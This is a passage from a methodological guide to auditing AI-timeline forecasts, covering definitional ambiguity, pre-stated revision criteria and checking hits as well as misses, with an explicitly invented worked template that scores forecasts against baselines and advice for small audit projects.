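Summaries can also make definitions unclear. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report on AI timelines defines artificial general intelligence as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote describes it as AI that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. An AI system could meet the first definition years before the second, so an auditor should grade the forecasts using the definition in the questionnaire.

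### Saying in advance what would change a verdict

One grader of Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" marked its forecast that open-source models would fade as wrong. He said he would reopen the verdict if open models fell more than about 18 months behind the best proprietary ones for two generations in a row. This is much better than a promise to keep an open mind, but it leaves room for argument about what counts as a generation and how to measure the gap. He could instead name an index, a threshold and a date on which he will check.

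An auditor should distinguish new evidence from a new scoring rule. If whoever maintains the test corrects a score, or someone finds a missing paragraph of the original forecast, the auditor may need to change the verdict and should log the reason. If the auditor just decides that half credit would be fairer, the audit should show the new verdict beside the old one.

The auditor should also check hits as carefully as misses. Forecasters are more likely to complain about a miss, so most challenges will raise the score. Suppose an audit has ten hits and ten misses, and one verdict in each group is wrong. Rechecking only the misses raises the hit rate from 50% to 55%, while rechecking everything leaves it at 50%. An auditor with little time can recheck a random sample of both.

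### A filled-in template

In this invented example, an auditor took all 12 numerical forecasts from one newsletter's 2024 issues. Ten could be graded, and the auditor listed the other two as unresolvable because nobody had measured the outcome. Two people graded every forecast, and one of them disclosed that she used to work with the newsletter's author. These are the records for two of the ten forecasts:

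| Field | Capability forecast | Compute forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "The best score on Test R, version 1, by any publicly available AI system by 30 June 2026" | "Operations used in Company A's largest training run finished by 31 December 2025" |
| How the author forecast | Median and 60% range, from judgement | Median and 60% range, from a trend |
| Conditions | None stated | None stated |
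| System and budget | One attempt per question; cost limit not stated | Whole run, including reinforcement learning |
| Joint observations | None | Not needed, because the trend is in compute itself |
| Provenance | Test-keeper's own results, not repeated by others | Estimates by one research group |
| Backtest | None | None |
| Source of the outcome | Leaderboard, saved on 1 July 2026 | The same group's estimate, saved on 2 March 2026 |
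| Resolution rule | "Publicly available" means that anyone can buy access | Use the central estimate and report its range |
| Baseline | Two-year trend in best scores | Two-year trend in Company A's runs |
| What would change the verdict | The test-keeper withdraws the score | Company A publishes its own figure |
| Corrections | 9 July 2026: score raised from 68% to 69% after the test-keeper removed faulty questions | None |

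The newsletter's author revised both forecasts after a year, so the auditor keeps each version and compares it with a baseline built from the data available when that version was issued. Lower interval scores are better, and the compute scores are in doublings.

| | Original, 1 June 2024 | Revised, 1 June 2025 | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test R: median** | 55% | 68% | 69%, or 74% if systems open only to selected partners count |
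| 60% range | 40% to 70% | 58% to 78% | |
| Baseline's 60% range | 47% to 77% | 60% to 84% | |
| Interval score | 30, or 50 with the 74% | 20 | |
| Baseline's interval score | 30 | 24 | |
| **Compute: median, × 10²⁶** | 1 | 2 | 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 4 |
| 60% range | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 4 | |
| Baseline's 60% range | 0.5 to 4 | 1.25 to 5 | |
| Interval score | 3.6, with a range of 2 to 7 | 2 | |
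| Baseline's interval score | 3 | 2 | |

The original Test R forecast tied with its baseline under the auditor's rule. If systems that only selected partners can use also count, the outcome is four points above the range, and its score worsens to 30 + 5 × 4 = 50. The revised forecast beat its baseline under both rules.

The original compute forecast did worse than its baseline if the central estimate is correct, but better if the true figure is below about 2.3 × 10²⁶. The estimate's range extends well below that, so the auditor should record the comparison as undetermined. The revised forecast tied with its baseline.

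For a panel of forecasters, the original and revised columns should contain forecasts from the same people. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times, so the rise in their average ratings can't have come from people joining or leaving. The averages don't show that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

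### What a small project can leave out

One person grading 100 forecasts in spare evenings can't do everything on these lists. The item that takes the most work is usually a second grader, but without one, readers can't tell how far the results depend on one person's leniency. Having someone else grade a random 20 forecasts takes less work. If the two graders disagree on three, the disagreement rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. That estimate is rough, but it would reveal a serious problem if there were one.

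A small project can also skip the conversion between two versions of a test and mark the affected forecasts "undetermined", though it will then have fewer results. It can leave out the baseline if it reports only what came true and makes no claim about skill. It doesn't need to publish code if readers can redo the arithmetic from the table. The auditor can mark the disputed verdicts instead of calculating the overall result under every alternative, but most readers won't do that calculation themselves.

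Even the smallest audit should include the sampling rule, the exclusions, the exact wording of each forecast and the source of each outcome. A commenter could correct Spicer's evidence on training compute because Spicer had named the model he relied on. Saving a copy of a forecast takes about a minute and may be impossible once the forecaster has deleted the page.
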